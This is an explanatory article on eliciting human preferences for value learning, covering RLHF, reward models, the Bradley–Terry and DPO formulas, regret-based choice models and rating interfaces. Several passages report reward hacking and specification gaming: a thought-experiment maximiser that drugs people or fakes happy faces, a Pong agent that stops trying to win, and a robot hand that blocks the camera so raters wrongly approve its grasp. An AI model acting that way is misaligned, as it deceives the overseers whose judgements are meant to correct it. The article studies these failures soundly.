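# Tools for eliciting human preferences in value learning: how they work with current AI and what they leave unsolved

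## What is value learning, and why does it need tools for asking people?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence such as their judgements, words and behaviour, instead of giving it a goal that a programmer wrote by hand. The most direct way to get this evidence is to ask people. Elicitation means getting people to express a preference or a value in a form that others can record and use. Elicitation tools are the software and procedures that choose what to show people, ask them questions and store their answers for training a machine-learning system. Much of this work now goes into chatbots. Raters, who may be paid or volunteers, compare a chatbot's replies, and the developers train the chatbot on the results.

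### Policies and rewards

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, one such model, gives George W. Bush's name and then drifts into text about senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

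That further training needs a target, and the vocabulary for targets comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Lambert's example is a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of that temperature and 0 otherwise. The rule that assigns these rewards is the reward function, and the rule for switching the heater on or off is the thermostat's policy. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold, because that brings more reward.

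For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself and the action is a whole reply. The reward function is hard to write. One line of code can check a temperature, but nobody has a line of code that gives good replies high numbers. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both poems. A reader can form an opinion about which is better, but there is no fact to check it against, as there is for the name of a president.

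### Why the goal resists being written down

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes how a written goal can go wrong. If a system far more capable than any person has the goal of removing cancerous cells from a human body without harming that human, nothing in the goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects along the way. Another example is a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later conceded was flawed. He suggested training a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then building a system that maximises the happiness it recognises. The easiest way for that system to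 score well is to manufacture enormous numbers of small animatronic figures that look happy. If a programmer adds a rule that only real humans count, the system drugs them. If the programmer then bans drugs, it stimulates their brains directly. Each rule blocks one method, but the system is still maximising the wrong quantity. Soares borrows the general explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: when an objective mentions only some of the things that can vary, an optimiser will often push the others to extremes, and people may care about one of those.

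Search programs far simpler than the machines in these thought experiments already find solutions that nobody foresaw. Soares cites a genetic algorithm from 2002 that was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. It instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. As for the cancer example, a current chatbot can easily explain why a medical researcher must not kidnap anyone, so ignorance of what people meant is less of an obstacle than it looked in 2015. But Soares had separated that from the main difficulty, which is that a system can understand an intention and have no reason to follow it. Training still has to give the system the right goal. Humans, similarly, know what sex is for in evolutionary terms and use contraceptives anyway.

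He proposes approaching the problem the way programmers approach recognising cats. Nobody can write down rules that pick out a cat in a video, so programmers collect labelled examples and train a recogniser. Value learning does the same with outcomes, so somebody has to label them.

People could supply them by demonstration, performing the task while the machine infers the goal or copies their behavior. This fails when people cannot perform the task, such as steering a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Judging is often easier. Someone who cannot control that robot can still easily see which of two attempts went better, and Lambert makes the same point about text, where telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

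### The experiment of 2017

Relying on human judgement is difficult because reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of practice, and no one can grade all of it. In 2017, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind had people judge a tiny sample of a machine's behaviour, fitted a reward function to those judgements, and let the machine practise against the fitted function (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Others had already trained machines on human feedback in simpler settings, but this team made it work at the scale of the reinforcement learning of the day.

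The learner, which either controlled a simulated robot or played Atari video games, began by acting at random. From time to time, the software showed a person two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person could pick the left clip, pick the right, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell". A second neural network, the reward predictor (now called a reward model), learned to assign scores that fit these choices, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula linking scores to comparisons. The learner trained to raise its predicted score, and its changing behaviour supplied new clips. These steps all ran at the same time.

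On tasks with a known score, the team hid the score from the learner and used it afterwards to measure how well the method had done. Contractors did most of the judging on these tasks, with a guide to what counted as good. For one hopping robot, they were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair of clips, so a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

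| Task | Comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most; better than ordinary training on the driving game Enduro; never past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moves forward on one leg |
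| Staying level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, though changes in the background confused it |

The last three rows matter most, because no ready-made reward function existed for those behaviours. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that it produced a less elegant flip than human feedback did. The team judged this single comparison by eye, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback on all three new behaviours. The curves for real human feedback on the other tasks also come from one run each, so small differences there mean little. The costs are harder to dispute. Five thousand answers took roughly five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. People judged less than 1% of the learner's behaviour;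 *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the figure at around 0.1%.

The method failed in two ways. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. The reward predictor had no human comparisons from the situations that the improved player had reached, and its predictions there were wrong. In the other failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, and the raters approved because it seemed to be grasping it. OpenAI solved this by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that people could judge depth, which changed the display but not the learning algorithm.

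### From robots to chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this loop to language models. Developers first fine-tune a text predictor on example answers so that it responds to questions. Raters then compare its replies, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they would favour. Finally, the policy writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because the reward model only approximates people's judgments and optimising too hard for its score will exploit its mistakes. Lambert credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible, and in 2026 describes it as one of several training stages. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, that check now supplies the reward. Preference training helps most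 with tone, format and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

### The five parts of an elicitation tool

Accounts of RLHF tend to give little detail about the step where a person looks at a screen and decides. The reference model in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) divides the path from machine to person and back into five parts: data sampling, visual transformation, interactive display, analysis and interaction, and feedback.

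The set-up comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study at the AI company Anthropic. Its crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a chatbot and chose between two possible replies at every step. Suppose one of them types that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. (The message and the two replies are Lambert's, who uses them to illustrate style.)

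First, the system samples two replies, either from the same model or from two different ones. One bluntly says to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins by calling the stress a normal reaction, then suggests a single quick run-through and a rest. The model could have produced countless other replies, but the crowdworker will judge only these two. If both had been blunt, the crowdworker's answer would have given no information about warmth.

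Visual transformation is any processing of the replies before they are displayed. Here there is none, so the crowdworker sees the replies as plain text, side by side. That is probably fine for two short paragraphs. Shi gives computer code as an example where it isn't, since a person choosing between two programs must read both and perhaps run them.

The display shows the conversation so far, with the two candidate replies at the bottom and space for notes and an overall rating. Shi's comparison of interfaces leaves the "interactive display" entry blank for this one. The crowdworker cannot collapse a reply, link matching passages or bring up more detail.

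Then the person thinks, which is what Shi means by analysis and interaction. Crowdworkers are told to choose the more helpful and honest reply. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what such words mean, because they thought human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. One crowdworker may find brisk advice more helpful, while another may think a frightened person needs sympathy first. In 2017, by contrast, the contractors had a written order of priorities for the hopping robot.

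The comparison yields very little feedback. The crowdworker marks a point on an eight-point scale between the two replies, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Training then discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which reply won. If the warm reply won, the preference data includes the conversation, both replies and which one won, but not why. The crowdworker may have preferred its sympathy, its better advice about rest, or its greater length.

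Shi complains that alignment research treats most of this as an implementation detail. The framework is a way to sort designs, and Shi tries it out on six interfaces, but it is not in itself evidence that a better interface yields a better-behaved model. It also fits tools that show people a machine's outputs more easily than tools that interview people about what they value. An interview starts from a question, so the framework's first two parts have to be read more loosely.

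### Two kinds of difficulty

Some of the things that can go wrong in this process are practical. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Human answers also take time, especially when people have to judge something longer than a two-second clip. And people make mistakes, often enough that Christiano and colleagues built their reward predictor on the assumption that a person answers at random one time in ten. The robot hand was a practical problem too, because everyone agreed on what counted as holding the object, but the raters needed a better view to tell whether it did.

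Other difficulties would remain after any such improvement. In *New year, new research agenda post*, Steiner (2022) calls them conceptual problems and defines them as the problems that would still prevent us from designing a satisfactory value learner if we had unlimited computing power. Steiner says a common symptom is that the designer has to stop and ask what a given part of the algorithm should do.

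The nervous speaker illustrates the difference. With an unlimited budget, a developer could find out how almost anyone would choose between the two replies, under any wording of the question. Those choices wouldn't determine what the chatbot should learn from them. Shen and colleagues list several possible aims for an AI system, including what a person instructs, what the person's behaviour reveals as a preference, what the person would want if rational and well informed, and what is objectively in the person's interest. Someone might prefer the soothing reply tonight but give a better talk tomorrow after the blunt one. More comparisons would measure that preference more precisely, but the developer would still have to decide whether the chatbot should learn the preference or the interest.

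## How does a person's choice become a training signal?

In the nervous speaker example, the stored comparison records only that the warm reply was chosen over the blunt one. Training requires a number for each reply, including replies that nobody has judged. Deriving those numbers from choices requires a choice model, an assumed mathematical link between what people value and which option they pick.

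### From choices to scores

The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works like a raffle. Each reply holds some quantity of tickets, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. Ticket numbers have to be positive, but it is convenient to let scores take any value, so a reply with score a gets exp(a) tickets, where exp is the exponential function. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

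P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(a) gives the second, which depends only on the gap between the scores.

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the warm reply 1.2 and the blunt reply 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses the warm reply is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 1/1.45, or about 69%.

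Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it computes a cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chose the warm reply, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater chose the blunt one. The slope of this loss determines how strongly training widens or narrows the gap between the two scores. Its size equals the probability the model gave to the reply the rater didn't choose, which is 0.31 after the expected choice and 0.69 after the surprising one.

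When the gap between two scores is large, the plain formula treats a mistake by the rater as nearly impossible, so training will distort the scores to explain it. Christiano and colleagues guard against this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which would lower the 69% in the example to 67%.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, which replaces the final next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. The rest of the network turns a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Because similar replies produce similar lists, one judgement about a warm reply also changes the scores of other warm replies.

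Comparisons don't fully determine the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the gaps between them, and so the predictions, unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Many versions of the model also multiply the gap by a number for the rater's consistency. Doubling that number and halving all the scores gives the same predictions, so the data can't be used to separate how much a rater cares from how carefully they choose. The basic formula also uses one set of scores for all raters, even though raters disagree.

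Raters can also rank several replies at once. A ranking of K replies yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four replies give six comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking takes less work than judging each pair separately, but the resulting comparisons are not independent. If a rater carelessly puts the best of four replies last, three of the six comparisons are wrong. A ranking also cannot record that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which separate questions could reveal.

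### From scores to behaviour

The reward model then trains the policy. For each reply that the policy writes, the reward is

score − τ × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the current policy gives to the reply and q is the probability that the original model gave to it. The second term is the penalty for drifting, and τ (the Greek letter tau) sets its weight. A reply that has become 20 times likelier than it used to be pays about 3τ. Averaged over replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

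The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(score/τ), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write the warm reply and the blunt reply. With τ at 1, the trained model favours the warm reply by exp(0.8), about 2.2 to one, which is 69% again if we ignore all other replies. With τ at 0.1, it favours the warm reply by exp(8), nearly 3,000 to one. The blunt reply then almost never appears, even though the reward model gives it a three-in-ten chance of winning a comparison. A weak penalty can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a near-certainty in the chatbot.

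Nobody can apply the formula directly, because rescaling would require a score for every possible reply. Many systems instead use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which moves the policy gradually towards the best one by limiting how much each update can change it. PPO takes a lot of computation because the policy has to generate new replies for every round of updates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It takes the formula for the best policy and solves it for the score:

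score = τ × ln(p / q) + τ × ln Z

Z is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible reply, and it's the only part that nobody can compute. But it is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two replies to one prompt, so Z cancels when we subtract one score from the other. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two replies:

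loss = −ln σ( τ × [ ln(p_A / q_A) − ln(p_B / q_B) ] )

Here A is the reply the rater chose, B is the other reply, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as before. The chatbot's own probabilities now serve as the scores. Training compares them directly with the stored choices, without having the chatbot write new replies.

DPO is much simpler to run than a method that trains a separate reward model, but it still assumes that a single score per reply explains people's choices and that the Bradley–Terry curve relates scores to choices. Liu and colleagues conclude from current theory that neither method is always better. A separate reward model can do better when comparisons are scarce or the choice model is wrong. DPO is most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to represent the preferences well.

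### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

Training a model on the comparison "A is better than B" sometimes lowers A's score or raises B's, although one would expect it to make the model more likely to write A. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) observed this in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*. They trained six Llama models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on a public set of comparisons called UltraFeedback, and recorded the scores of the chosen and rejected replies before and after each training step. Others had reported the same effect earlier.

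This can happen because the loss contains only the gap between the two replies. Suppose a training step lowers A's probability from 4% to 3% and B's from 3% to 0.5%. A used to be 1.3 times as likely as B and is now six times as likely, so the loss has gone down. But the model now writes A less often, and the 3.5 percentage points that the two replies lost have gone to replies that nobody compared.

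This happens because the scores of both replies depend on the same parameters. If raising one parameter adds 1 to A's score and 2 to B's, training lowers that parameter to widen A's lead, and both scores fall. With many parameters, a training step can likewise lower A's score when parameter changes affect both scores in much the same way but affect B's more strongly. Pairs of replies with nearly the same wording are plausible examples.

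Bareilles and colleagues prove that if training has settled at a well-behaved minimum of the loss, adding one more comparison in favour of A, with a very small weight, cannot shrink A's lead over B. This holds for DPO and a broad family of similar methods. It does not cover a variant called IPO, which pulls the lead towards a fixed target and can therefore narrow a lead that is already larger than the target.

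To guarantee that A's own score rises, they need a much stronger condition, on a matrix with a row for every possible reply. They think this condition is highly unlikely to hold in a language model. The guarantee would hold for a model that stored a separate score for each reply, with no shared parameters, but that model would learn nothing about a reply that differed from A by one comma.

The experiment follows single training steps in fairly small models, so it doesn't show how often a finished chatbot ends up avoiding what raters chose. It does show that preference training doesn't reliably produce more of what raters choose, though it is often described that way. Picking the better of two bad replies also isn't a request for more replies like it.

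### Pushes, demonstrations and off switches

Comparisons are only one kind of evidence about what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many other kinds fit the same formula if we treat each as a choice, even when the person never saw a list of options. To apply the formula to a piece of human behaviour, we specify what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × reward), where the reward is that of the robot behaviour the option stands for and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

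A person who switches off a robot has chosen between switching it off and doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot was about to take, and switching it off stands for its path so far, followed by standing still. The choice therefore shows that the person preferred the robot standing still to it carrying on, and the robot can learn that whatever it was about to do was bad.

A demonstration is more informative than a comparison of two paths because the person chooses from all the paths they could have shown. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the choice can show that the person dislikes tracks on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the same route gives information about both, because the person could have shown a path that misses the goal but didn't.

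Physical corrections need more interpretation. When someone pushes a robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and each push stands for a version of the planned path that bends smoothly through the new position. Similarly, the options for an instruction are all the instructions the person could have given, so the formula accounts for what they didn't say. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with never moving, but someone who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so.

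When each signal has a probability given the reward function, a learner can combine the signals by multiplying their probabilities, as long as the signals are independent given that function. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to combine sources for robots. It starts with a rough reward function, such as one learned from demonstrations, and corrects it by adding a second function trained on comparisons. On a simulated button-pressing task, this method reached a 100% success rate, while fine-tuning the demonstration-based reward with comparisons got stuck at 20%. A script rather than a person made the comparisons in the main simulations, so the result is more about the learning method than about human answers.

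The weak point of the scheme is that the designer has to guess which options the person was choosing between. A robot that treats not being switched off as approval will learn the wrong thing if the person was in the next room. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### What are people comparing?

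Even for plain comparisons, the choice model can be wrong about what people look at. A clip of robot behaviour contains several moves, so the model has to combine their rewards into one number, whereas a single reply has only one score. Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards within the clip to get a sum called the partial return, and most later work, including that of Cao and colleagues, does the same.

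In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points, so the first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

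They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. Where moves have predictable results,

regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total from the end)

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) uses a delivery game in which the difference is easy to calculate. Each move a van makes subtracts 1 from the score, collecting a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. If the van starts five moves from the destination, the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In one clip, the van picks up a coin over three moves but ends up eight moves from the destination. In the other, it makes three moves straight towards the destination.

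| | Detour for the coin | Straight ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best total from the end of the clip | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of people will pick the detour if they choose by partial return, but fewer than 1% will if they choose by regret. If people pick the straight path, an algorithm that assumes partial return will misestimate the value of coins or the cost of driving.

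Partial return has another defect, which would remain even if people followed it perfectly. Suppose each move earned 1 point instead of costing 1. Every three-move clip would gain the same 6 points, so the gaps between clips and the predicted choices would not change. But a van that earns a point for every move does best by driving around forever and never delivering anything. The learner cannot distinguish these two reward functions using comparisons between clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues prove that regret avoids this problem, because with unlimited comparisons that follow regret, the learner can recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

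Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and the safe option is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. People who always choose the better outcome will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing with either prize, so we can't tell from their answers whether the gamble was a good idea. Someone who judges by regret ranks the decisions instead, so their answers change with the prize.

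The regret model also assumes something about people, that they recognise good play when they see it, which is harder in fields they don't know well. Still, it predicted people's real choices better than partial return did in the 2022 study. In one later control group, whose members were not told how to choose, regret predicted 69% of choices and partial return 54%.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer a possible explanation for why methods based on partial return have worked. If an algorithm assumes partial return while people choose by regret, it learns a function that gives 0 to the best move in each situation and a negative number to every other move, according to how much long-run reward that move loses. Used as a reward, this function leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward, and a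 learner can improve faster on it because each move's number already includes its long-run consequences.

Small errors can spoil this. If an error makes some circular route add up to slightly more than 0, the agent will repeat that route forever. If every circular route adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to end the task as soon as possible, even when it should carry on. The team ran 1,080 simulations to compare this use of the learned function with simply taking the highest-valued move. The results differed in 75 simulations, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best circular route's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

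For chatbots, the distinction mostly disappears when training treats each reply as a complete task, but it matters in longer conversations. Suppose a chatbot answers the nervous speaker by asking how long the talk is. The question gives the speaker little advice, though it may be the best next move. Standard training scores each reply as if nothing followed it. On Knox and colleagues' reading, this need not be short-sighted if raters look ahead, because a rater who judges by regret has already considered what the question leads to. Their reading changes what the score means but leaves the training program the same.

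### Training people to fit the model

When people's choices don't fit the choice model, researchers usually look for a better model, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the choices instead. They taught players the rules and point values of the delivery game, then showed them pairs of short clips. Because the researchers had set the point values, they could check how closely the players' choices followed each choice model and whether a reward function learned from those choices led to good play.

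They tried three methods. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. This could not work in practice, because calculating these numbers requires already having the reward function. The second trained people to calculate one of the two, had them practise with feedback, and then asked about it directly, for instance "which path has the highest score so far?" The third only changed the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

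Two follow-ups made the task harder. In one, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a new game about a spaceship. The other repeated the change of question in a delivery game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place. Because a good decision can turn out badly in this version, the researchers added a third choice model, the change in expected return, which, unlike regret, includes luck. The question for this model was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

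| Method | Target | People (method / control) | Choices that the target predicts, control → method | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
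| Training, then new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

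Displaying the number and training people to use it both clearly shifted their choices. Changing the question had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for partial return. In the game with chance, neither question significantly moved people towards its own target, but the question for the change in expected return unintentionally moved them significantly towards regret.

Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because the people trained in regret had learned two games and a harder calculation. They rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group, and were less confident in their calculations. The control group already followed regret 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

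Better agreement with the choice model did not always improve the learned rewards. People trained in partial return followed it much more closely, yet the reward functions learned from their answers did worse than the control group's. The likely reason is the defect described above. Few of the clip pairs showed one van finishing early while the other kept driving, so the answers gave little information about whether driving was good or bad in itself. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind, the results improved for every group. In the spaceship game, training in regret did not change people's choices, but the learned rewards still improved. The researchers conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their results contradict this.

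Most of these groups are small. The statistical tests count several hundred individual answers, but these come from only nine or ten people per group, so the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded people who failed a comprehension check. In the main training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the regret training may have helped people understand both the game and the rule. In the experiment with different questions, the check removed 33 of 60 people.

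### Is it legitimate?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to give answers that suit an algorithm. They defend this seemingly backwards approach by saying that it changes only how people express their values, not the values themselves. That is a fair description of the delivery game, where teaching people a rule for comparing clips was a bit like telling them to report a temperature in Celsius. Everyone had learned that a coin was worth 1 and the destination 50, and the researchers could check the learned reward against those values.

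People who rate chatbots bring their own values, and there are no official point values to check the result against. If raters are trained to follow a rule for what counts as better, their answers will follow it whether or not they believe it. This seems to have happened even in the game. After the experiment, the researchers asked people how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The regret group averaged 6.3. The partial-return group averaged only 4.2, barely above the midpoint, although three quarters of their choices matched partial return. Many of those choices would therefore be misleading if they were later treated as preferences.

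Once raters have been trained to follow a choice model, researchers can also no longer use their answers to show that the model is wrong. Researchers know that partial return describes people's choices badly because people who received no instruction kept making choices that it didn't predict.

No version of the question is neutral. When people are asked "Which path do you prefer?", each person has to decide whether luck should count, and the data don't record what they decided. Asking them to judge the decision and ignore luck makes the question clear, and seems no worse than any other clear instruction. Telling them that the path with the higher score so far is always better also gives them the answer, which is much harder to defend when the purpose is to find out what they value.

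Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention the possibility of asking both kinds of question and keeping the answers separate. Raters would prefer winning a lottery to losing it when judging outcomes, but would still call buying the ticket a mistake when judging decisions. This takes more of the raters' time, but they don't have to apply a rule they only half agree with.

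## How is preference data collected for current models?

Chatbot developers most often ask a rater which of two replies is better and by how much. Lambert's example is a five-point scale from "A is much better", through a tie, to "B is much better". Raters can also answer in other ways. The table shows what a rater might enter about the warm and blunt replies to the nervous speaker.

| Format | A possible answer | What it records |
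| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-way choice | Warm reply | Which reply won |
| Graded preference | Warm reply, slightly better | The winner and the size of its lead |
| Ranking | Warm, then some third reply, then blunt | An order without distances |
| Single rating | Warm 6 out of 7, blunt 5 | A level for each reply |
| Thumbs up or down | Blunt: thumbs down | Approval or disapproval of one reply |
| Marked passage | "Stop overthinking" is dismissive | Where the fault lies |
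| Written critique | "Good advice about sleep, but it brushes off the fear" | A reason, in the rater's own terms |
| Rubric | Practical advice 2 out of 2, tone 0 out of 2 | A score for each quality that somebody listed beforehand |

Giving extra detail takes raters more time, and training often discards it, as it did with Anthropic's eight-point scale. Developers usually turn ratings into comparisons too. One method pairs the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A lone thumbs up, which mostly comes from buttons in products, comes without a worse reply to pair it with, so it needs a training method that learns from separate good and bad examples.

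OpenAI used two of these formats for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its contractors rated each reply from 1 to 7 overall and ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found lower agreement at Anthropic, where researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons; chance alone would produce 50% agreement.

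Raters who can only choose between replies cannot reject them all. Lambert notes that the winning reply may well be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than its rival. Some newer tools let raters reject every reply. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts saw replies from several models in random order, labelled them great, acceptable or unacceptable, and could write a better one themselves. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters still chose between two replies, but first they highlighted passages in both and gave a reason for each highlight. This made them read both replies closely, and the data show which sentences bothered them.

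### Do the formats agree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate replies from a small language model one at a time, from 1 to 7. Separately, they had people compare the same replies in pairs, with ties allowed. They turned the ratings into comparisons, so that a reply rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two formats gave different results for 59% of 500 pairs.

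Most of these mismatches are mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which happens easily when a rater can give both replies a 6. But in the just over 40% of pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners were opposite about a third of the time, or in 14% of all pairs.

Some of the mismatch between ratings and choices comes from disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 63% agreement, counting it as half a match when one side called a tie and the other picked a winner. Applying the same rule to their figures for ratings and choices also gives 63%. By this measure, switching from ratings to choices changed the results about as much as switching raters did.

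The format mattered more when the team tested models. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both kinds of feedback because the team had too few human answers. Each reward model picked the best of 64 replies, and human judges compared its picks with replies from an older OpenAI model. When the judges chose between replies, the win rate was 34% without a reward model, 39% with the one trained on ratings and 45% with the one trained on choices. When they rated replies instead, the model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5 points and the one trained on choices by 4.3, a difference that favours ratings if anything. A developer who both collects choices and tests with them will therefore tend to conclude that choices are the better format.

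*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), written in 2022 but not released until October 2026, is a larger comparison of formats. In the study, 360 people adjusted either a text summariser or the colours of a photo by judging outputs for up to 20 rounds, and the software chose new settings to try after each answer. Some people rated one output at a time and others chose between two. The remaining groups judged several outputs at once, by rating each on a slider, ranking them without ties, ranking them with ties, or placing them on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent" that showed both order and distance.

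People who rated single outputs needed more rounds than those who chose between two. In the summarising task, people who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" more often than those who could declare a tie. Scales without a midpoint may similarly force people to report preferences they don't have.

Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking with distances and report that it did best in both tasks. Their statistics support this for photos, where the software's estimate of how much people liked the results was highest with this format. For summaries, the ranking with distances did not differ significantly from the other two rankings on this measure, and the two-way choice seems to have done better than it. The participants were also tuning a tool to their own taste, which is easier than supplying data for a chatbot that strangers will use.

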